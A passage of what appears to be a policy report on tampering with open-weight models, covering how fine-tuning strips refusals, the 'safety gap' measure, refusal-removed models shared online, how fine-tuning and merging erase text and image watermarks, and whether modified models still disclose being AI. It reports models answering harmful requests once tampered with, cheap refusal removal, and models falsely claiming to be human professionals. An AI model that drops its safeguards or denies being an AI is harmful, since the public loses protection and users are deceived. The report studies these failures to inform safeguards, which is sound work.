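Hossain and colleagues also read a few answers themselves to check the automatic grading. Three of ten replies from the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct were refusals. After LoRA fine-tuning, all ten replies addressed the request directly. The sample is tiny, and a direct reply can still be harmless, but the change is in the same direction as the automatic scores.

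An attacker doesn't need to find the best method. Averaged over all the malicious methods, the ordinary models of this size scored between 0.82 and 0.85, only slightly below their worst case. The attacker doesn't need much hardware either. Across all 21 models, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, which needs less hardware, produced a mean score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for fine-tuning the full weights. On these results, a rule that excused developers only when removing a refusal takes serious effort would excuse very few of them.

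Some smaller models have lower harmfulness scores after malicious tampering, but not because they resist it better. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 after tampering, against 0.84 for the base version of Qwen3-8B, yet the two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Comparing models by this score alone could therefore make a less capable model look safer than it is.

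Post-training had no consistent effect either. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, which suggests that post-training added a little resistance. In the Llama family, the post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, most clearly among the smallest models. Post-training had made the Llama models better at following instructions, and they kept that skill after tampering, so their harmful answers were more detailed. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little resistance to lose.

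The exact scores depend on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained for grading, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76, though the broad pattern stayed the same. A contract or standard that set a maximum StrongREJECT score would therefore have to name the grader, or a supplier could lower its score by 0.09 by switching graders.

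In preliminary tests, size did not protect the two larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried. They used one malicious method on both models, with 30 attempts each. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller relative. A second method, tried only on Qwen, gave 0.88 for the larger version and 0.89 for the smaller. These results do not support relying on scale alone to preserve refusals, but two models are too few to show that larger ones are easier to tamper with, and both are smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

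### Why the cap on lost ability matters

Heavy fine-tuning can severely damage a model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit and looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%, where random guessing would score about 10%. A model this impaired may agree to anything, but its instructions for doing harm are unlikely to be useful. Without the limit, the benchmark would count it as one of the most dangerous results.

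Increasing the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, most of all for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Some attackers would accept such a loss, since writing a passable scam email takes much less ability than planning a complicated intrusion. Hossain and colleagues concede that a successful attack need not always preserve general ability. Their scores are therefore a fair guide to what an attacker who needs a capable model could get, but may understate what other attackers could get.

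MMLU-Pro is also only a rough check on specialist skills. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow the MMLU-Pro score at all. A developer worried about biological weapons should therefore test biology skills directly after tampering.

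Across 48 combinations of model and tampering method, changes in the exam score were only loosely related to changes in the StrongREJECT score, so neither test can replace the other.

### Losing refusals by accident

TamperBench included two harmless kinds of fine-tuning, which used ordinary prose with no dangerous content. They made models more compliant with harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.35, far below the 0.85 it reached under malicious tampering but higher than a company would want in a product it had advertised as safe.

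The 0.35 figure is better read as a bad case than an average one. Hossain and colleagues used the same search for harmless training as for harmful training, so they kept whichever settings did the most damage to refusals. An engineer who fine-tunes a model once, with settings chosen to improve legal drafting, may do less damage. The result also comes from a single set of texts, and other harmless data could produce a higher or lower figure.

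Ordinary fine-tuning plausibly removes refusals because its examples never show the model refusing. Each example rewards the model for continuing or answering, so training can weaken its tendency to refuse without affecting anything the engineer is measuring. That would also explain why screening the data for harmful material does not prevent the loss of refusals.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether modification can weaken refusals by accident, using 50 and 1,000 conversations in which every reply was safe. They are concerned that a company may publish the weakened model or sell access to it, so that people who would never have modified a model themselves can use one that refuses less.

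In these experiments, fine-tuning on either harmless or harmful examples typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and multiple-choice tests did not reveal it. A company that read a sample of its model's written answers might have noticed a change, but would have had no particular reason to suspect that its refusals had changed too.

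### The safety gap

StrongREJECT measures how fully a model complies, but a fluent and confident answer may be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply a model's accuracy on questions about a dangerous subject by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this product increases when someone removes the safeguards.

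Dombrowski and colleagues measure a model's accuracy and its compliance separately. Ideally, a single test would put realistic dangerous questions to the model and compare its answers with an expert's, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be a hazard. To measure accuracy, they use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. If a model does refuse, the toolkit uses the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal can't hide the model's knowledge. To measure compliance, they use 1,111 openly dangerous requests, and the grader records only whether the model complied.

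The following example uses invented numbers for two imaginary models, and assumes that removing the safeguards leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Invented figures | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Compliance with safeguards intact | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Compliance with safeguards removed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Effective dangerous capability, intact | 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.020 | 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 |
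| Effective dangerous capability, removed | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.450 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 |
| Safety gap | 0.450 − 0.020 = 0.430 | 0.720 − 0.016 = 0.704 |

An inspector who tested both models as the developer shipped them would rate the larger one slightly safer, because it refuses a little more often. Once the refusals are removed, however, the larger model is much more dangerous than the smaller one.

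Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards did not significantly change it.

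The effective dangerous capability of most intact models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, because better refusals offset greater knowledge. The one exception was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which complied noticeably more often than its relatives even before modification. Once refusals were removed, effective dangerous capability rose with accuracy, so the gap between intact and modified models grew with size. Five Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion weights, showed the same growth.

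These results are the best evidence that refusal training hides knowledge without removing it. If the training had erased the model's knowledge of biology, accuracy would have stayed low after someone removed the refusals, and that person would have gained little.

The measure does not check whether the answers to the dangerous requests are correct, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that it will overstate the danger if models are worse at those requests than at the multiple-choice questions. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score about 0.25, and small values should not cause much alarm. The pattern is a reason to measure the gap in a new model, but it cannot replace that measurement because it comes from only two model families, both from before 2026.

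### Altered models in circulation

People can download models whose refusals others have already removed. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the platform took down one that its creator had marketed for offensive cyber operations, a use that the platform's content policy appears to forbid. It left up similar models from other accounts and others by the same creator, including an altered copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that the creator claims refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Uploaders have an interest in understating refusal rates, but this figure is close to the 10% that Hossain and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious tampering.

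The total includes only models that their uploaders labelled, so it leaves out models that lost their refusals by accident and models whose creators preferred not to advertise the change. It probably also counts the same altered model several times, since people republish popular models in compressed versions. The tagged models are a small share of the platform, about one in 290 if compared with the 1.86 million models Laufer and colleagues had already found there a year earlier. The total also doesn't measure how many people use these models, or for what.

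Many of those uses may be legitimate. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same investigation, reports that the developer of one removal tool attributes most of the demand to research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A model that refuses to discuss malicious code is of little use to an analyst studying it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Arditi, whose research underlies the removal of refusals by direct editing, would like to see work on customising models without removing every safeguard.

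Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that making altered models available to everyone is different. The difficulty of removing a refusal protects the public only until one capable person has done it and uploaded the result. When an obligation relies on refusals, how hard removal is for the most skilled volunteer therefore matters much more than how hard it is for the average user.

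### Whether a weak model without refusals is dangerous

Removing refusals from a model that lacks dangerous knowledge adds little harm. The safety gap reflects this because the product of accuracy and compliance stays low when accuracy is low, however often the model complies. OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss after testing an adversarially fine-tuned version. The argument is sound for small models and the most severe harms.

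But it depends on open-weight models staying weak, and in cybersecurity they have not. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. It was therefore four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of the model's cyber abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed. CAISI has since found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, is better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits (programs that take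 advantage of a software flaw).

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. According to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

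Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk puts the cost of removing the refusals at about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but its claim about ability has outside support. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, so it usually fails. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although the leading closed models remain ahead.

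Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can download the same models. Defenders can also use closed models earlier. Through Anthropic's restricted programme, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model appeared. But that head start lasted about five months, so an organisation that takes longer than that to install security updates gets little benefit from it.

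A model can trail the frontier by years and still be good enough for some kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In June 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures. These examples involve image models, and modifying such models may add an ability as well as remove a safeguard, so they are not direct evidence about refusals in chatbots.

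## Watermarks: which model changes erase them

A text watermark is a slight preference for some words over others that only a detector with the right key can measure, so readers don't notice when a model stops watermarking its text. The loss of refusals is easier to see, since anyone can send the model a dangerous request and read the answer. Rounding the weights hardly affects a good watermark built into them, but a short period of ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of it.

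### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text watermark, which is applied as the model generates text. Before the model picks each token (roughly, a word), the watermarking code uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. The green list always contains the same fraction of the vocabulary, γ (gamma). The code then adds a constant, δ (delta), to the model's score for every green token and converts the scores into probabilities as usual. Because the lists change with the previous token, the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

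A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red word has a 99% chance, the green word's chance rises only from 1% to about 7%. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word where only one fits, but it is weak in predictable text, such as computer code or a memorised passage.

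The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green words. A person writing without knowledge of the lists would pick green words at about the rate γ, so the detector calculates how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words and g is the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the typical variation due to chance.

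In a 200-word text with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If 80 words are green, z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9, and only about one unmarked text in two million would score that high. If 58 are green, z is about 1.3, and nearly one unmarked text in ten would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z = 4, which requires 75 green words at this length and should give a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A looser threshold, with a 5% false positive rate, requires 61. A text with 58 green words falls below both thresholds, even if the model that wrote it still slightly favours the green list.

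Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. Most of the texts they missed had predictable wording.

The false positive rate from the formula is less dependable. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the measured rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. Repetition is one possible cause. If a pair of words happens to count as green, a person who uses it ten times gets ten green words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase only once. A rule that sets a maximum false positive rate should also require developers to measure it on real human writing.

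### Why the mark vanishes when users run the model

Because the code adds δ outside the weights, text from a downloaded model has no watermark when users run the model without that code. The count then falls to about 50 green words in 200, and z falls to about zero. A detector set to a 5% false positive rate will flag about 5% of the model's texts, the same share as for human writing. The weights are unchanged, so comparing the file with the original would show no difference.

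A company that runs its own model doesn't have this problem. According to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, and the company is working to add it to older ones. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) identifies the text mark as a version of SynthID-Text, which also acts as the model picks each word. By 8 November, Anthropic listed two models launched before August, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as marked. A generation-time watermark suits late addition because it needs no retraining. A developer who has already published a model's weights can't add one to the copies that other people run.

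### Putting the mark into the weights

To build an in-weights watermark, researchers have tried training a preference for certain words into the model and editing the weights directly.

In distillation, the developer starts with two copies of a model and runs the green-list code on one of them, the teacher. The developer then trains the other copy, the student, until its probabilities match the teacher's altered ones. The student learns which words the key makes more likely after each preceding word, so the original detector works on its output.

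GaussMark watermarks a model by adding a small amount of random noise to some of its weights. To test a text, the detector computes which small changes to the original weights would make that text more likely, then compares their direction with the noise, which serves as the key. An unmarked text matches only by chance, so the test has a known false positive rate. Detection is slower because it requires calculations with the original model for every text.

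Another editing method, Unremovable, adds a fixed random amount to the final score of each word in the vocabulary. Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider it durable on current models, because it needs an extra component that no prominent open model has, which a user can easily find and disable. The favoured words are also the same in every context, which makes them easier to work out from the output.

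*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) avoids the extra component by changing the model's existing output layer. This layer is a matrix, U, that turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next word. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, where ΔW is the product of three smaller operations. The first groups summaries by meaning, the second chooses among a limited set of green lists, and the third raises the scores of the words on the chosen list. Passages with similar meanings tend to get the same list, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original.

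All these methods have to balance the strength of the mark against the quality of the text, and some marks are weak even before the model is modified. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) chose settings that preserved text quality and allowed 1% false positives. On news text from an unmodified Llama-2-7B model, they detected the distilled mark in 58% of texts and GaussMark in 71%. Their own method, which strengthens GaussMark through further training, reached 98%. A developer should therefore measure how well a mark works on the unmodified model before claiming that it survives modification.

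### Compression preserves marks and fine-tuning removes them

Gloaguen and colleagues put several in-weights watermarks into Llama-2-7B, modified each marked model in ways that users commonly do, and then had it write 200-token continuations of 100 news articles. The table shows the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. The fine-tuning results all come from these news continuations, even for models fine-tuned on mathematics.

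| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Quantization to 4 bits, three methods | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Pruning half the weights, three methods | 0.98–1.00 | 0.91–0.97 | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| LoRA on general text, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
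| Full fine-tuning on general text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Full fine-tuning on general text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Quantization and pruning did little damage to the watermarks. Both are meant to shrink a model while changing its output as little as possible, and the watermark is part of that output. A company that only compresses a watermarked model to run on a laptop can therefore reasonably expect the watermark to survive, but it should still check, because some watermarks are weaker to begin with.

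Fine-tuning, by contrast, teaches the model to imitate new text. Because that text carries no watermark, the model learns to stop favouring the green words, even if nobody is trying to remove the mark. Five hundred steps of full fine-tuning on general text cut the distilled mark from 0.99 to 0.35, and 2,500 steps cut it to 0.22. Each test used only 100 texts, so each figure could easily be off by several percentage points, but that is far too little to explain the drop. The model's text remained fluent throughout, so its user would have no reason to suspect a problem.

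Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a watermark fades fastest in the subject that the fine-tuning covers. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, 55% of news texts were still detectable, but none of the marks proved durable in mathematical answers. People who train a model on mathematics mostly want it to do mathematics, so a durability test should use the kind of text that the modified model will produce.

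Longer watermark training helps the mark survive fine-tuning, within limits. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the distilled mark into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the true positive rate on general text was 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the standard mark. A model trained from scratch on only watermarked probabilities reached 0.96. The gains were smaller after fine-tuning on general text, where longer training raised the rate from 0.73 to 0.84 and training from scratch gave 0.79. The benefit also levelled off, and one version with much less watermark training was more durable than versions with more. Such training would be expensive for a large modern model, and the GPT-2 results don't show whether it would work.

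It might be simpler to restore the watermark after fine-tuning. *WAPITI* (2024) proposes transferring a watermark from a base model to models fine-tuned from it by combining their weights. This could help a downstream modifier who wants to comply with a marking duty, but that modifier, or someone further downstream, would have to carry out the transfer.

### Training a mark to survive merging

Merging models weakens a watermark when only some of them carry it. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, merging the model carrying the distilled watermark in equal parts with the unwatermarked original halved the watermark's true positive rate. When the original made up most of the merged model, every watermarking method performed poorly.

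*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* describes a defence in which, at each training step, the developer temporarily merges the model being trained with its unmarked original, in varying proportions, and adjusts the trained model so that the mixture still produces the mark. With the detector allowing 1% false positives, this raised the true positive rate after one common type of merge by an average of 25 percentage points, and by 51 in the best case. Before any merging, the new mark was about as detectable as the standard one and reduced text quality no more than it did. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, roughly three times as much computing as standard distillation, which took four hours on four.

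The defence doesn't stop fine-tuning from weakening the mark. In the same experiments, fine-tuning cut the average true positive rate from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject the model had learned, and to between 28% and 40% on others. But when the researchers merged two fine-tuned descendants of a model with the new mark, the mark was easier to detect in the merged model than in either parent. A company could therefore recover some of the lost detectability by merging several specialist versions of one marked model. The experiments covered chains of two or three merges on models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and real families of models can have longer chains.

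In 93% of the settings tried, a single merge with the unmarked original damaged the watermark more than a realistic chain of merges with the same share of marked weights. A developer can therefore use that one merge as a demanding test without first creating a family of fine-tuned models. The exceptions were in mathematics, so a model for that subject needs its own test.

### What newer marks achieve

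OpenStamp is the strongest of these methods on an unmodified model. Bakshi and colleagues detected at least 99% of the texts it watermarked at a 1% false positive rate, with little loss of quality. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits had no noticeable effect. When they continued training Llama-2-7B on web text using LoRA, OpenStamp, GaussMark, Unremovable and the distilled mark all faded, but OpenStamp faded most slowly.

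They also tested instruction tuning, the common kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. After the same training, they measured watermark detection in continuations of news articles and in answers to typical chatbot requests, allowing 1% false positives for both.

| Watermark after instruction tuning | News text | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Unremovable | 0.97 | 0.71 |
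| Distilled green list | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| GaussMark | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The distilled mark survived almost intact in news text but went undetected in more than nine in ten chat answers, so a developer who tested only news text would miss the failure. The exact figure is uncertain because 0.09 is an average of three runs that differed considerably, but the other marks also did worse on chat. The right-hand column matters more for a company that is legally required to mark its chatbot's output.

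Someone might try to remove OpenStamp by discarding the altered output layer and training a new one. Bakshi and colleagues found that even after 800 million tokens of training, the model's text was still far worse than before. On this evidence, replacing the layer is not worthwhile, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weakens the watermark and leaves the model useful.

OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original weights private, because anyone who could compare them with the marked version would find the change. This rules out the many existing models whose unmarked weights are already public. The detector also has no built-in false positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text vary by source. Developers have to set its threshold by testing it on a wide range of human and machine writing.

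Mixture-of-experts models contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) watermark such a model by training three secret experts to favour a green list. To check a text, the developer runs it through a private copy of the marked model to find where those experts would have acted. The detector then counts the green words at those points and compares the total with the number expected from the unmarked model.

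Across eight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the method detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token texts at a nominal 1% false positive rate. It lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and by 1.8 points in coding. The text also became about 14% less predictable to another model, a rough sign of lower quality.

te Lintelo and colleagues followed two of the models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, through later changes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left true positive rates of 90% and 86%. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning they were 60% and 66%, compared with 17% and 19% for the distilled mark and 39% and 37% for a version of GaussMark. That is a clear improvement, but the fine-tuning used LoRA, which is generally gentler on watermarks than retraining all the weights. The results therefore don't show that this mark would survive the full fine-tuning that defeated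 the earlier ones.

The mark even carried over to an ordinary Llama model that te Lintelo and colleagues trained on text from the marked models. They detected 79% and 81% of its output. Paraphrasing did more damage, leaving 35% and 57% detectable, and only about half of texts were detected at 100 tokens. Like OpenStamp, the method depends on keeping the unmarked weights secret. Te Lintelo and colleagues designed it to trace stolen models. A developer could use it for an open release, but would have to run the detector for everyone else.

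Setting the detector's threshold also requires care. Te Lintelo and colleagues first set it for a 1% false positive rate using only text from the unmarked OLMoE model, but the detector wrongly flagged 4.7% of human texts. When they also used human writing and text from other models, the rate fell close to 1%.

### What a missing mark proves

If a teacher or regulator finds no watermark in a text, how much this proves depends on the true positive rate, which fine-tuning may have lowered without anyone noticing.

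Suppose a detector is run on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from one AI model, and it wrongly flags 5% of the human texts, leaving 950 unmarked. If the watermark is intact and the true positive rate is 0.99, the detector misses 10 AI texts, so an unmarked text has a 10 in 960 chance, or about 1%, of coming from the AI. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, when the true positive rate has fallen to 0.22, the detector misses 780 AI texts, and the chance rises to 780 in 1,730, or 45%. That is close to the 50% chance before the test, so the lack of a mark is almost no evidence that a human wrote the text.

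In general, for equal numbers of human and AI texts:

Chance that an unmarked text is from the AI = (1 − true positive rate) / [(1 − true positive rate) + (1 − false positive rate)]

The table applies this to the distilled watermark, using the true positive rates that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The last row covers the case where the user has left out a generation-time watermark.

| State of the model | True positive rate | Chance that an unmarked text is AI-made | Chance that a flagged text is AI-made |
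|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.99 | 1% | 95% |
| 500 steps on mathematics | 0.75 | 21% | 94% |
| 500 steps on general text | 0.35 | 41% | 88% |
| 2,500 steps on general text | 0.22 | 45% | 81% |
| Generation-time mark left out | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |

A positive result keeps more of its value than a negative one when a watermark fades. If half of all texts come from the AI, about four in five flagged texts do, even with the badly faded mark and its true positive rate of 0.22. If only one text in ten comes from the AI, the detector flags 22 AI texts and 45 human texts out of 1,000, so two-thirds of the flagged texts were written by people. Even with an intact mark, nearly a third would be. A 5% false positive rate is useful for comparing watermarks in research but far too high for disciplining a student.

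The calculation also overstates how well the detector works, because it assumes that every AI text comes from a model with the same key. In practice, some will come from models that never had a watermark, and the person checking rarely knows how many come from altered copies. If half the AI texts come from intact copies and half from copies with 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, an unmarked text has a 29% chance of being AI-made. A platform should therefore report an unmarked text as "no mark found" and not suggest that a person wrote it.

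Without the key, it is harder for an inspector to tell whether a whole model is marked. Desyatirikov applied a published test for hidden watermarks to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. The test compares the model's word choices after different sequences of digits. None of the ten initial versions of the test detected the mark, although the same test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had marked.

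Desyatirikov then found one way the test could fail. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the words just before it repeat an earlier sequence. The test has the model copy a sequence from the prompt, so if the operator's software counts the prompt as earlier text, it switches off the mark exactly where the test looks for it. This happened in the experiments on the small model, but Desyatirikov doesn't know whether Anthropic's software works this way.

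A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused some requests more often than others, which violated a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the formal result was inconclusive. In a separate check, an unmarked Qwen model produced a pattern of similar size. An inspector without the watermark key can miss a real watermark or mistake ordinary patterns in a model's output for one.

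The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to make a means of detection available, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model needs access to the developer's detector before it launches its own product. Without that access, it can't reliably tell whether its changes have erased the watermark. Methods such as OpenStamp need the private original weights, so only the original developer can run the check.

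### Marks in image generators

Many image generators work in two stages. A large network gradually turns random noise into a compressed version of a picture, and a decoder then expands that into pixels. A developer can train either part to leave a hidden signature in the picture that a matching detector can read.

*GaussMarker* (2025) describes methods that put the watermark in the model's decoder or in its main network. Stable Signature, an earlier method, retrains only the decoder, so that every image carries the developer's signature. AquaLoRA marks the main network to resist people who have access to the weights. The reasoning is that the main network holds the model's essential knowledge, so tampering with it risks damaging the pictures. The decoder holds much less of that knowledge, so it offers the watermark less protection.

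*Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that existing watermarks withstood simple changes to pixels but not fine-tuning of the generator. The fine-tuning was intended to remove the watermarks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning erases an image watermark.

Another gap arises when people customise an image model with LoRA files, the small, often shared add-ons that teach it a particular artistic style or subject. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AuthenLoRA*, point out that existing methods either mark the base model or verify the add-on file, and that neither reliably carries a mark through to the pictures people make with the add-on. They train the style and the watermark together, so that any image made with the add-on carries its mark. This protects the add-on's creator, but it works only if the creator chooses to add a watermark.

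*LoRA-Key* (2026) puts its watermark in a separate add-on, which users can combine with a style add-on without further training. This makes marking easy for a cooperative user, but the separate file is also easy to leave out. A developer who wanted the mark to reach every user would need to build it into the released weights.

*MOLM* (2025) also uses LoRA-style components, and a key determines which of them are active in different parts of the generator. It says an image watermark should be invisible, keep the pictures realistic, resist removal and forgery, and let a detector trace it to the right model. A rule for open weights would also need to state that the mark must survive fine-tuning, compression and the use of add-ons. The percentages measured for text watermarks can't show whether an image watermark meets that requirement, because an image signature works differently from a preference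 for certain words.

### How signed metadata differs

Anthropic's Claude puts a watermark, a hidden pattern, in the text it writes. It also attaches digitally signed metadata to the media files it generates, recording where they came from (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026).

A valid signature is much firmer evidence than a watermark, because checking it doesn't require counting words and judging whether the total could be due to chance. Signing also doesn't depend on the model's weights, so a company can quantize, merge or fine-tune an image model and still sign every file, provided it keeps the signing software and protects its key. A business that customises open models can therefore guarantee a signature more easily than a watermark, which may fade with each round of training.

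Like other metadata, though, a signature is easy to strip from a file. An unsigned image could be a photograph, a screenshot of an AI image, or the direct output of a model whose user never turned on signing.

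## Disclosure: whether a modified model still says it is an AI

Disclosure behaviour is a model's tendency to give users information they are owed. Users can read or hear a disclosure directly, whereas a watermark or signature is useful only to someone with software that can read it. But an operator can suppress much of this behaviour with one sentence of instructions, without changing the weights, and researchers have barely begun to measure how much of it survives fine-tuning.

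### What models disclose and where the habit comes from

Each common disclosure behaviour can come from the weights, the operator's system prompt or the interface, and some have more than one source. Researchers have measured only some of the losses in the last column.

| Behaviour | Usual source | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting to being an AI when asked | The weights, unless the system prompt overrides them | Fine-tuning; an assigned human role; an instruction to deny it |
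| Naming the model and its maker | The weights, or a system prompt that the hosting company adds | Fine-tuning, especially on another model's answers; running the model without the host's prompt |
| Stating limits, such as being unable to examine a patient | The weights | Further training on confident specialist text |
| Adding a warning to risky advice | The weights, or fixed text in the interface | Fine-tuning; a new version of the model; a redesigned page |
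| Pointing a user in crisis to help | The weights, sometimes with a filter and a banner around the model | Fine-tuning; leaving out the filter or the banner |

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces how a small version of OLMo 2, whose developers have published its intermediate stages, started to call itself an AI. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection of text close to the one the developers used for pretraining, and about 2,664 times per billion in the sample conversations they used for fine-tuning. Given prompts about inner life, the pretrained version referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations and the fine-tuned version in 31.1%.

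The habit also depended on formatting. Chat models receive a conversation inside a template, with hidden markers that show whose turn it is. Without the template, the finished model's references to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. A downloaded model run with the wrong template could therefore lose much of the habit even though its weights are unchanged. Šekrst was studying claims about consciousness, so these percentages don't show how often the model would say it is an AI when asked directly. They also may not apply to larger commercial models, which go through much more post-training.

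### How an operator's instructions suppress it

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) audited sixteen open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. Each model held 50 conversations under each of six system prompts, for a total of 19,200 answers. With no system prompt, or one that described the model as an AI assistant, at least 99.8% of answers acknowledged that it was an AI. When the prompt gave the model a human profession, the average fell to 36.2%, with 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models falsely claimed to have had years of medical training.

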